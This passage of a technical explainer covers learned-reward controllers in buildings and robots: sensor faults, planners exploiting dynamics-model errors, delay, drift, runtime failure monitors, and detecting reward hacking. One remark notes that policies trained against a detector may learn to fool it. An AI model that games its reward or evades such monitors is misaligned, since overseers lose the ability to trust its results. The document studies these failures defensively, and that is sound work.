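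The controller used 20.9% less heating energy than a constant setting, after adjustment for the weather. When the team also adjusted for indoor temperature, the saving fell to 8.0%, which suggests that much of it came from a colder house. The house averaged 18.3°C, while the occupants' preferred schedule averaged 19.5°C. The sensor mismatch can't fully explain the lower temperature, because the cost weights also allowed the house to stay cool, especially at first.

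The occupants reported discomfort three times. The last two times, the recorded temperature was 18°C, which matched both the thermostat setting and their stated preference for that time. Some rooms may have been colder than the measured air, or 18°C may have been less comfortable than the occupants had expected. Either way, a score based on that reading would have shown nothing wrong.

The software never allowed a setting below 17°C, regardless of the learned weights. But the thermostat enforces this minimum using its own sensor, so a bedroom far from the thermostat could still be colder.

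### Relying on one sensor

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents show how much damage a single faulty sensor can do when an automatic system repeatedly acts on its readings. The system, called MCAS, followed fixed rules written by engineers, not a learned reward. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too steep.

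The first accident, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, killed all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the two sensors' readings already differed by about 21 degrees during the takeoff roll. MCAS used only one of the sensors. KNKT listed this as a contributing factor, and the news site Medcom.id reproduced the list.

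Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault, and Boeing's certified design included a warning for when they disagreed. But in the installed software, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered this after the aircraft entered service, judged that it didn't affect safety, and scheduled a fix for the next display software update.

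The crew of the previous flight had reported speed and altitude disagreements caused by the faulty sensor. The maintenance instructions for those reports required a visual inspection of the angle-of-attack sensors but no test of their values, so following them could not have revealed the bias. KNKT concluded that the missing warning contributed to the engineer's failure to fix the sensor. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

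The second accident, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 157 people. Ethiopian investigators blamed Boeing alone, while the American and French agencies, the NTSB and the BEA, also cited pilot error (AviationPros, *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, 2023). The Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor failure to electrical faults, but the NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. The BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian analysis of how MCAS contributed.

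A building controller that reads one thermometer can fail in a similar way, though more slowly and usually less dangerously. In both cases, the system keeps correcting for a condition that doesn't exist, and each correction makes the real situation worse.

### Redundancy, recalibration and uncertainty

A disagreement between two sensors can reveal a fault, but not which sensor is faulty. That may be enough if the machine can stop safely or hand over to a simpler controller. If one thermometer has a 1-degree bias, averaging it with a second reduces the bias to half a degree, while taking the median of three removes it, apart from ordinary noise. The median is the majority vote from the model of corrupted rewards, and it fails for the same reason if more than one sensor is wrong. Three thermometers on the same sunny wall can all read high together, and three cameras on the same side of a robot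 can all miss an object behind its hand. Sensors of different types, such as a camera and a force sensor in the gripper, are less likely to fail together.

Engineers also have to choose how much disagreement between sensors to tolerate. Readings differ across a building even when every sensor works, but an alarm that allows differences of up to 1.5 degrees will miss a 1-degree bias.

Recalibration removes bias or drift if the reference instrument is accurate, but it doesn't help with a blocked view or a badly placed sensor. The error can grow unnoticed between calibrations. After a calibration, a learned model may still be fitted to the old readings. Engineers can reduce this mismatch by recording the time of each calibration and correcting or discarding earlier data before they retrain the model.

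Uncertainty estimates are the weakest protection against a steady bias. BCOOLER's ten networks all learned from the same sensors, so if a thermometer always reads 2°F low, they all learn to predict the same low reading. Suppose they predict 44.5°F with a disagreement of 0.3°F. BCOOLER adds the two and gets 44.8°F, which is below the limit of 45°F, although the water is actually at 46.5°F. Disagreement can help when a reading jumps to a value that was rare in the training data, but a sensor stuck at an ordinary value should not increase it.

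An engineer who knows how far a sensor may drift between calibrations can subtract that amount from the limit. In the example of the four cooling settings, a margin of 1 degree would have made the controller choose setting B despite the faulty thermometer, and kept the building at 24°C. With an accurate thermometer, the same margin would make the controller choose setting A and use an extra 8 kW for as long as the margin is in place.

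## Wrong predictions, delays and changing conditions

A reward model can rank recorded outcomes correctly and receive accurate sensor readings, yet still lead a controller to the wrong plan. The planner uses the model to score predicted outcomes, some of which are impossible. The scene also changes while the planner computes. Over months, equipment wears and people change their habits, so the model's training data go out of date.

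### Scoring predictions that match nothing real

Bakshi and Bose's planner predicted outcomes with the true simulator, so their scorer only rated states that could occur. A physical robot must rely on a dynamics model, which can predict impossible states. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, asked what score such states should get.

Talvitie's example is a simple video game in which a ship fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit in the center of a target adds 20, and any other hit adds 10. The explosion on the screen shows which kind of hit it was. The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. If the patch is too small to include the bullet below a target, the model predicts a garbled explosion that never appears in the real game.

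No recording contains the garbled image, so the recordings don't show what reward it should get. A hand-written reward function that detects the correct explosions works perfectly in the real game but gives the garbled image no reward. In the planner's predictions, each shot therefore loses a point and gains nothing, so firing never improves the predicted score.

The remedy is to run the game and the dynamics model side by side with the same actions. The reward model then learns to give each predicted image the reward that the game paid at that moment. If *s* is the real state after some actions, *z* the predicted state after the same actions, and *T* the number of predicted steps, the average error in a predicted return is at most

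$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat{R}(z_t,a_t)\right|\,\right]$$

The older bound adds the reward model's error on real states to a penalty for every wrong prediction, as if each one caused the largest possible error in the reward. In the new bound, a wrong image adds no error if it gets the right score. A garbled image of a center hit adds an error of 20 if scored at 0 and none if scored at 20. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that actions in the predicted continuations don't depend on the state, as when they are chosen at random.

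Talvitie tested three reward models in the game, each used at every decision. With the small patch, planning failed with the perfect hand-written reward and did poorly with a reward learned from real images. With a reward learned from predicted images, it did about as well as planning with a perfect dynamics model.

This training can't restore information that the dynamics model has lost. If the same garbled image follows center hits and other hits equally often, the best score to give it, on average, is 15, which is wrong for both kinds of hit. The reward model also becomes specific to one dynamics model, so engineers who replace that model have to retrain the reward model.

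Schneider, Belousov and colleagues (2022), in *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation*, encountered the same problem with a physical robot arm that had to push a ball up a tilted table without dropping it. The reward was 1 when the ball was in a target zone, minus a small penalty for large movements. Neural networks learned to predict this reward, and the controller used them four times a second to compare about 6,500 20-step plans.

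Some predicted states placed the ball where it could never be, so the reward networks had no data about them. Even a few predictions scored too high could lead the planner away from a good plan. Schneider and colleagues therefore also trained the reward networks on predicted states, paired with the measured rewards. They judged the problem notable but less severe than the buildup of errors in the dynamics model. The arm learned the task from scratch in about 21 hours.

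Neither experiment used human preferences. To apply the method to preferences, engineers could ask people to rate recordings of real attempts, then train the reward model to give the predicted videos of those attempts the same ratings. The method might have helped Nair and colleagues' drawer-opening arm, which learned its reward from real images but used it to score predicted ones.

### Exploiting errors in learned physics

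A planner with a correct reward formula can still overestimate its reward if its dynamics model is wrong. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) planned with hand-written rewards and learned dynamics in five simulated tasks. With learned models, the planner often predicted more reward than it received. This rarely happened when it used the true simulator as its dynamics model.

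The overestimates were worst for a humanoid with many joints, where they occurred at almost every step. The planner found actions that the model wrongly predicted would make the humanoid float in midair. Among the other tasks, the planner exploited errors most where two moving bodies touch, as when a finger spins an object or a cup catches a ball on a string. In the cup task, it often planned to move the ball into the cup through the bottom.

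The learned model correctly predicted collisions between ball and cup for ordinary sequences of actions. Only the planner's search found sequences for which the model wrongly predicted that the ball would pass through the cup. Contact makes such errors easier to find because a tiny change in position determines whether the ball bounces off or continues, so a small error there changes the rest of the predicted motion.

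Average prediction error didn't reveal the problem. Training models on longer sequences kept lowering the error on held-out recordings, but in two tasks the planner's reward also fell. In the cup task, a model with coarse time steps earned a high reward although its error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. For this task, modeling the cup as solid matters more than predicting exactly how the ball bounces. Averaging over several networks doubled the reward in the cup task but didn't prevent failure in the humanoid task.

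### Short plans and frequent replanning

Spieler and Behnke found little sign of exploitation in tests of their gradient-based planner, Dream-MPC, on a simulated two-link pendulum that has to swing upright. The planner used a learned model of the simulator's reward and looked 15 steps ahead. Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke think the short horizon and replanning at every step probably explain the result, but they did not test this, and they note that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

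This result doesn't contradict Lutter and colleagues, because the pendulum never touches anything. Their planners also replanned 50 to 100 times per simulated second, and still overestimated how well their plans would work. Replanning limits how long a robot follows a bad plan, but the next plan may exploit the same error.

Prediction errors have fewer steps to build up over a shorter planning horizon. In the navigation task of *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, predicted returns exceeded actual returns by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans and by about 2.1 with 10-step plans, so plan length explains only a small part of the excess.

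Planning only a few steps ahead can also cause failures. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners on 16 simulated arm tasks. The planner scored each five-step plan by how close it came to a target, using a fixed distance formula rather than a learned reward. When the real simulator provided perfect predictions, success fell from 92% for targets five steps ahead to 41% for targets 20 steps ahead. An arm may have to move around an object before grasping it, and a short plan that begins this detour can score worse than one that heads straight for the target.

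For distant goals with a learned dynamics model, the success rates were:

| Planning method | Success |
|---|---|
| Five-step predictions, no replanning | 23% |
| Five-step predictions, replanning from new observations | 30% |
| Predictions that reach as far as the goal | 47% |
| Nearby intermediate targets from an expert | 76% |

A prediction network 81 times larger did not extend the distance over which five-step plans were reliable. Intermediate targets let a robot keep its plans short and still head toward its goal, but someone has to supply them. A learned progress score could serve the same purpose if it rewards necessary detours.

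Engineers can also restrict which actions the planner considers. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidates near the action that the robot's existing policy suggests, because implausible actions lead the dynamics model away from its training data. But if the range is too narrow, it will not contain the correction the robot needs.

### Acting on an old observation

Even an accurate model makes wrong predictions if it starts from an outdated position. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) defines inference delay as the time between taking an observation and having the resulting actions ready to execute. A car traveling at 15 meters per second with a delay of 200 milliseconds moves 3 meters between the observation and the start of its plan.

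Suppose the car observes a stopped truck 25 meters ahead and compares two plans. Braking at 5 m/s² would stop it after 22.5 meters, and braking at 7 m/s² after about 16. Both plans avoid the truck in the prediction, which ignores the delay before braking, so a scorer that values comfort reasonably prefers the gentler one. But when the car starts to brake, only 22 meters remain, and it hits the truck at about 2 meters per second. The harder plan would have stopped it almost 6 meters short of the truck.

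If engineers know the delay, the planner can calculate where the car will be in 200 milliseconds and plan from there. This works well for the car itself, because the planner has the commands the car will carry out in the meantime. It works less well for people nearby. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 meters per second covers 30 centimeters in that time, and may stop or turn.

Engineers also have to measure the whole delay, including communication time. The robot in *Acting While Understanding* (2026) receives its actions from a separate server, and the model's published speed does not include the 10 to 15 milliseconds that this communication typically adds.

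### More search or fresher data

Scoring more plans may reveal a better one, but it takes longer. If a planner scores plans one after another at 1 millisecond each, going from 16 plans to 256 raises the delay from 16 to 256 milliseconds. A car moving at 15 meters per second travels 0.24 meters during the shorter delay and 3.8 meters during the longer one.

Graphics processors weaken this link because they score many plans at once. Dream-MPC evaluates far fewer predictions than the sampling planner it replaced, but it only reduced the time per decision on the pendulum task from 18.8 to 18.2 milliseconds. The difference can be larger when the processor is busy. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a network to improve a plan step by step. This method uses 9 predicted sequences per decision, while the strongest competing planner uses 9,000. It matched or exceeded existing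 planners in three task domains, and was up to 67 times faster when several control loops shared one processor.

The cooling-plant controller BCOOLER has only minutes between commands, too little time to score every combination of settings. Five possible values for each of 12 settings would give 244 million combinations, which would take about 40 hours to score at BCOOLER's rate of 100,000 per minute. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues wanted each decision to use observations no more than a minute old, so their software builds each action one setting at a time and drops combinations that break a rule as soon as it can. It also tries more values close to the current settings than far from them. The smaller search keeps the observations recent, but the controller may miss a good combination that differs greatly from the current one.

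### Moving while the model computes

Most recent work on delay concerns large policies that generate actions directly, without a scorer. These policies typically need tens to hundreds of milliseconds to produce a chunk of actions, according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). While it waits, the robot can stand still or carry out the rest of the current chunk. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) offers the second option for a policy with a delay of 80 milliseconds. Carrying out the rest of the chunk keeps the robot moving, but the new chunk may not fit the position the robot has reached by then.

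*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) solves this by fixing the actions that the robot is certain to carry out during the computation. The policy then generates the remaining actions so that they continue smoothly from the fixed ones. *VLASH* (2025) instead estimates where the robot will be when the new chunk starts. If two movements remain, the software adds them to the current position and gives the policy the result. The camera image is still old, so the estimate leaves out anything else that has moved. *FutureRTC* (2026) also predicts the future observation, without changing the original policy.

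In *Acting While Understanding*, a slow module interprets the scene, and a fast one chooses new actions at every control step, using the latest finished interpretation and the robot's current position.

A planner with a slow reward model could use the same techniques by fixing the next few actions, predicting the state they lead to, and scoring only what comes after. Splitting the work is riskier for a scorer. If a large model approves a path and a person then reaches across it, the path stays approved until the model finishes its next evaluation.

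A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly, a distinction that *FASTER* (2026) says earlier work often overlooked. Suppose a robot starts a new computation every half second and each one takes 80 milliseconds. If an object moves just after the camera takes a picture, the robot may take up to 580 milliseconds to respond, even if its arm never pauses.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The crash shows what happens when a vehicle plans from a wrong prediction and has little time left to correct it, though it was not a learned-reward failure.

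According to the NTSB, the car's automated driving system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was traveling at about 45 miles per hour, so it was roughly 100 meters from her. Braking at 5 m/s² would have stopped it in about 40 meters.

The system classified the pedestrian first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never predicted her path correctly, and it did not slow down. *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that the software reset its tracking each time the classification changed. Without a record of earlier positions, software can't tell which way an object is moving. A perfect scorer would not have solved this problem, because a plan to drive on looks safe if the prediction puts the pedestrian outside the car's path.

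The system recognized that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking if braking could only make the crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to take over. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before the crash. The car's factory-installed collision-avoidance system was off, as designed, during tests of Uber's system.

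Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that better prediction would have left enough time to brake without faster computation.

### Equipment, seasons and people

Drift can make a score less reliable even if nobody changes the controller. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues report that chillers lose capacity and efficiency over months or years as minerals, dirt and biofilm build up on their heat-exchange surfaces, and that cleaning immediately makes them more efficient again. BCOOLER's reward, metered energy use, remains correct, but the controller ranks actions by forecasts of that reward, and those forecasts reflect the equipment's condition when the data was collected. Sensors also drift, and during the trials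 engineers repeatedly changed the software that passes BCOOLER's commands to the equipment.

Seasons can change the available actions. Some cooling plants can switch off their compressors in cold weather and cool the water with outside air alone. A model trained only on summer data has no examples of this.

People's preferences can change after a reward model has learned them. If a heating controller's reward was learned from a household that preferred 20°C and new tenants prefer 22°C, the reward still peaks at 20°C, and no sensor reading shows the mismatch.

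Drift and optimization can both widen the gap *g* between a score and the actual outcome, but engineers can separate them by running the old controller again from time to time. Let the old controller be the base policy, and let *t*₀ and *t*₁ be an early and a later period:

$$g_{\text{new}}(t_1)-g_{\text{base}}(t_0)=\underbrace{g_{\text{base}}(t_1)-g_{\text{base}}(t_0)}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{g_{\text{new}}(t_1)-g_{\text{base}}(t_1)}_{\text{optimization}}$$

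Suppose a learned comfort score and a survey of the occupants both run from 0 to 10.

| Period and controller | Comfort score | Survey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, old controller | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Fall, old controller | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall, new controller | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

Drift accounts for 0.5 of the gap and optimization for 1.5. In the fall, the new controller has a higher score than the old one but a lower survey result, so this is reward hacking.

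Alternating controllers daily served this purpose in the BCOOLER trials because both controllers ran with nearly the same equipment and weather. The trials excluded the first two hours after each switch to let water temperatures settle, but changes in people's habits may last much longer. If the new controller leads occupants to behave differently on the old controller's days too, the change will look like drift in this comparison.

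### When retraining helps

Retraining works well when new data show the consequences of the actions a controller has to compare. If a chiller that the controller runs every day becomes less efficient, the power meter shows it, and the next round of training can lower the chiller's rating.

Errors are harder to correct when the model underrates an action. Suppose a dirty chiller needs 430 kW and a second one needs 415 kW, so the controller uses the second. Technicians then clean the first, which now needs only 395 kW. The model still predicts 430 kW for it, so the controller keeps using the second and wastes 20 kW. Daily retraining doesn't correct the prediction, because the new records cover only the second chiller. BCOOLER can correct it because it occasionally tries actions whose results are uncertain, but only if its networks disagree about the cleaned chiller.

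Spieler and Behnke observed a similar effect in a simulated running dog. They used a value model trained alongside a weak policy, without a planner, to rate episodes from a much better policy. The model underestimated these episodes and gave nearly all of them the same value, apparently because its training data contained no such behavior. A model trained on data from a sampling planner made much smaller errors.

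Adding data from the wrong source can make a model worse. The old cooling-plant controller rarely varied its settings, and it had produced about ten times as many records as BCOOLER. When trained on both sets of records, the networks failed to learn how the number of running condenser pumps affected energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. The team suspected that the old controller's lack of variation was the cause and trained on BCOOLER's records alone.

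People's reactions can distort the data, and varying the controller's actions may not fix this. Suppose a heating controller runs the boiler less to save energy, and the occupants respond by plugging in electric heaters. The rooms stay at 21°C and the complaints stop. The retrained model then correctly predicts that the rooms will stay warm with little boiler heat, so the controller reduces the heat further. Its score, which is based on boiler energy and room temperature, improves even though the building's total energy use may rise. The heaters' electricity use is included in the building's electricity bill but not in the boiler's meter readings.

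## What can be verified before and during operation

A building's electricity bill would reveal the occupants' heaters, but it arrives weeks after the controller has turned down the boiler. A controller that certified its alignment at each decision would need proof, before it acts, that the action serves the intended outcome. There is a simple argument that no such proof is available:

1. Within one control period, the controller sees measurements and scores, not the outcome.
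2. The score cannot vouch for itself, because an error that makes a plan look good also makes the plan pass any check based on that score.
3. An outside check needs another sensor, another model, a person or a later result.
4. Each of these is late, covers only part of the outcome, or may share the scorer's error.

### How well the argument holds

Some outcomes can be measured within one control period. For example, a position sensor can detect whether a drawer is open. But the reading shows the result of the previous action, and the controller still has to predict the result of the next one. For a goal such as clearing a table without breaking anything, no single sensor can measure the outcome.

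Inconsistent scores can reveal some of a reward model's errors. If the model gives the same video a 1 under one wording of the instruction and a 5 under another, at least one score is wrong. Agreement between scores is much weaker evidence that they are right. In the simulated drawer task, five scorers trained on the same human labels agreed on the wrong plans despite high held-out accuracy.

An engineer can prove mathematically, before operation, that a program will never move a valve by more than 10 percentage points per cycle, whatever a neural network recommends. The proof covers every decision and needs no extra sensor, but this method works only for properties that someone can write as a formula.

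Whether every check is late, partial or compromised depends heavily on the machine. A person with a stop button is too slow to prevent a collision half a second away but fast enough to prevent overheating in a room that takes an hour to warm up. A check that may share the reward model's error often doesn't, especially if it uses a different type of sensor. The argument therefore rules out complete certification for an open-ended goal, but partial checks can still be useful.

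One option is to verify narrow properties. A controller can compare a temperature with a limit every few minutes, allowing a margin for sensor error, and DriveIRL's safety filter checks the braking distance of every path. These checks don't verify the rest of the goal. A building can stay within its temperature limits while wasting energy, and a robot that never touches a person can still open the wrong drawer.

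People may not need to be certain about each decision if failures are rare enough overall. A robot that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 300 independent attempts without a failure, so an engineer who sees such a record can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. This conclusion holds only if someone judged all 300 attempts correctly and future attempts resemble the tested ones. The rate must also be measured per attempt rather than per decision, because a controller that issues 40 commands per second makes 144,000 decisions per hour, and even one bad decision in a million would mean one about every seven hours.

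### Setting an alarm with conformal prediction

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a machine while it runs and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. Most monitors calculate a warning score at each step, and engineers must choose the threshold that triggers the alarm. Conformal prediction uses past runs to set a threshold that limits false alarms.

Suppose a robot has completed nine attempts successfully, and the highest warning scores in these attempts, in order, were

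0.21, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.34, 0.37, 0.41, 0.46 and 0.58.

If the next successful attempt takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has a 1 in 10 chance of coming out on top, so an alarm that sounds above 0.58 will interrupt at most 10% of successful attempts. Lowering the threshold to 0.46 raises the limit to 20%. In general, for *n* successful attempts and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest of the highest scores, with

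$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If *k* is greater than *n*, there are too few attempts to support the guarantee. A false-alarm rate of 5% takes at least 19 successful attempts.

The guarantee requires the old and new attempts to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) reduce each attempt to its highest smoothed score because readings within one attempt depend on each other. They warn that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the surroundings still break the assumption. Engineers therefore have to recalibrate the threshold as conditions change.

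The method also does not guarantee a limit on missed failures, because it uses only successes. A monitor that assigned random warning scores would meet the same 10% limit on false alarms but catch only about 10% of failures.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Ward and colleagues tested their monitor on recordings of a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data center. A technician more than 7,000 miles away steered the robot, so the test did not involve a learned controller. The team trained a world model only on normal runs. The model predicts the next camera images and joint positions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. High uncertainty suggests that the robot is in a situation unlike those in its normal work.

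With a target of at most 15% false alarms, the monitor flagged 95.1% of failed runs and passed 87.9% of normal ones. It calculated more than nine scores per second on a high-end graphics processor. But the test set held only nine failed and seven normal runs, and the share of normal runs it passed varied by about 17 percentage points depending on which runs set the threshold.

In one recording, the uncertainty rose shortly before the robot dropped a cable. It had also risen during three aborted attempts to grab the cable, which did not count as failures. The uncertainty returned to normal after the dropped cable left the camera's view, so a monitor that checked only the latest uncertainty score would have shown nothing wrong.

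Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combined two warning signals in a monitor called FIPER, because a robot in an unfamiliar situation may still cope well. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a neural network to copy the outputs of another network, which has fixed random weights, on observations from successful runs. The copy is accurate for similar observations and inaccurate for new ones. To measure the policy's uncertainty, the monitor calculates how widely a batch of action sequences generated by the policy scatters. Two tight clusters, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, count as less uncertain than an even spread.

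FIPER adds up each of two signals over a short time window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Its developers tested it on three simulated tasks and two tasks with physical robots, using policies trained to imitate demonstrations.

| Alarm condition | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Varies over time, no guarantee | 91% | 35% |
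| Both signals | Conformal, varies over time | 72% | 16% |
| Either signal | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% |

The combined signals had their highest detection rate with a threshold that the team's proof does not cover. The conformal threshold in the second row should have kept false alarms between 1% and 10%, depending on the setting, but they reached 16%. The tests included objects with changed sizes and positions, which probably explains much of the excess.

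A false-alarm rate of 35% causes more trouble when failures are rare. If a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 attempts, the monitor in the first row catches 91 failures but also interrupts 315 attempts that would have succeeded, so only 22% of its alarms are real.

With the unguaranteed threshold, correct alarms came after 30% of the maximum task time on average, compared with 47% for the conformal one. Römer and colleagues also examined an older monitor that adds up warning scores over each attempt. It detected failures mainly because failed attempts last longer, so its alarms came late.

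### Predicting failure from the policy itself

A small network can predict a large robot policy's failures from its internal activations while the policy runs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such monitor, VLA-TuG, which predicts both whether the robot will fail and how, for example by losing its grip. The monitor takes less than a millisecond per step.

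People marked the moment of failure in recorded attempts. The team trained the monitor only on data from before that moment, because later data would teach it to recognize failures that had already happened. On unseen tasks, this training improved early detection by up to 30% over the best previous learned monitor.

Many earlier guarantees covered only false alarms. VLA-TuG uses recorded failures as well as successes to find thresholds that satisfy

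$$P(\text{false-alarm rate} \le \alpha \ \text{ and } \ \text{early-detection rate} \ge \beta) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here β is the share of failures that the monitor must catch in time, and δ is the tolerated risk that the guarantee is wrong. To show with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that a fixed threshold catches at least 90% of failures in time (β = 0.9), engineers need at least 29 recorded failures, all caught in time.

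Both targets held in every experiment for which the method certified a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of experiments for older monitors. On tasks missing from the calibration data, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of certified experiments, compared with at most 21% for older monitors. This is a large improvement, but the target still failed too often on new tasks to be much of a guarantee.

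Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare a monitor for such changes. They started from SAFE, an earlier monitor that also reads a policy's internal activations, and expanded its training and calibration data with runs that had distracting objects, different backgrounds or reworded instructions. They tested both versions on a physical Franka arm with two policies, π₀ and π₀-FAST. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real.

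| Monitor | F1 with π₀ | F1 with π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

With π₀, both monitors did worse than a program that always predicts failure. That program scores well because the robot failed in more than half of its attempts. The monitors' scores are averages over nine alarm settings, so a well-chosen setting could do better, but an engineer would need data from the new conditions to choose it.

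Long tasks are also harder to monitor. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict the results of a policy's next actions, and a second network to judge from these predictions whether the attempt is likely to fail. In simulation, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged fell from 94% on tasks of about 250 steps to 78% on household tasks of about 8,600 steps. These figures come from the alarm setting that worked best in the tests, so results in use may be lower.

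Other monitors need less access to the policy. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the policy's commands, checking whether consecutive action sequences fit together and how large the movements are. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) checks for inconsistent behavior and a lack of progress without needing recordings of failures.

These monitors were tested mostly on policies that had learned from demonstrations, so the results provide little evidence about controllers that optimize a learned reward. An unfamiliarity detector might have flagged Bakshi and Bose's simulated arm when it lifted its hand into a corner that the training data didn't cover. It would be less likely to flag a robot that smoothly and consistently opens the wrong drawer. If engineers use a faulty reward model to select successful runs for calibration, those runs could include wrong-object failures,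 which the monitor would then learn to treat as normal.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Reward hacking can also show up as a difference from a trusted policy. Pan and colleagues tested this in simulation on policies trained with flawed hand-written rewards. For each task, they chose a small policy with acceptable results as the trusted one. They then ran each unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared the probabilities that it and the trusted policy gave to each action in the same situation.

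One of their measures is the Hellinger distance, which for action probabilities *p* and *q* is

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{p(a)}-\sqrt{q(a)}\right)^2$$

If the trusted policy has a 90% chance of accelerating and a 10% chance of braking, and the unknown policy has the reverse, the distance between them is 0.40. If this happens at one of 27 comparisons in an episode and the policies agree at the rest, the average distance is only 0.015, but the range (the largest distance minus the smallest) is 0.40. A detector based on the average can therefore miss a brief but decisive difference, while one based on the range can flag a policy because of a single harmless one.

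The table gives the AUROC, here the probability that a problematic policy gets a higher warning score than an acceptable one.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 81% | 76% |
| Highway merge, speeds monitored in too small an area | 75% | 57% |
| Highway merge, average speed instead of commuting time | 55% | 71% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 89% | 74% |
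| Pandemic rules, political cost left out | 60% | 88% |

Neither detector worked on every task, so an engineer would have to know in advance which one suits the flaw. A third measure, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, never did better than the average Hellinger distance. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so the percentages are rough.

A more basic weakness of the approach is that a better policy also differs from the trusted one. Engineers can use distance from familiar behavior to choose which policies to examine, but not to judge whether a change is an improvement. Pan and colleagues add that policies trained to avoid a detector's alarms may learn to fool it.

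### Judging behavior before it happens

People can inspect a reward model before it controls anything. The imaginary episodes that users judge in ReQueST, the method of Reddy and colleagues, are of four kinds:

- those with the highest predicted reward
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which show what the model considers unsafe
- those on which several reward models disagree most
- those least like the episodes already labeled

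For each kind, the software searches for the episode τ that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

*J* measures the target property, such as predicted reward, and *p* is the episode's probability under a learned model of the environment. A high λ keeps episodes realistic. Fully realistic episodes worked best in a car-racing game, but in a navigation task the user had to see unrealistic ones, because ordinary movement in the training environment rarely reached the trap that mattered later.

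Users can find errors in a reward model by examining the episodes it scores highest. In the navigation task, reward models trained only on ordinary episodes wrongly rewarded continuing past the goal, up and to the right, where the trap was. An imaginary episode with a high predicted reward would show the user this mistake.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users with real people. A program had to collect apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours to provide data for a world model. Contractors then watched clips generated by the world model and drew a curve for each, showing how good the situation was from moment to moment. They spent ten hours in total judging 500 random clips and 200 that the reward model scored especially high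 or low.

The finished controller used the learned reward at every decision to choose among 128 random plans. It collected two of three apples on average. A standard learning program collected all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Overall, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events. Those that did occur under ReQueST were all mistakes by contractors as they explored.

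The contractors had rated how close the controller was to an apple, so a controller that maximized their ratings would have stood beside an apple without eating it. The team anticipated this and added a hand-written bonus for eating, which shows that a reward model can match people's ratings and still need correction.

The method depends on people recognizing danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, a situation in which almost nothing looks wrong until the cup falls. The pre-training check for wrong-object failures also relies on human judgment, but it uses real attempts, so errors in a world model can't affect it.

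### A hotel cooling system on trial

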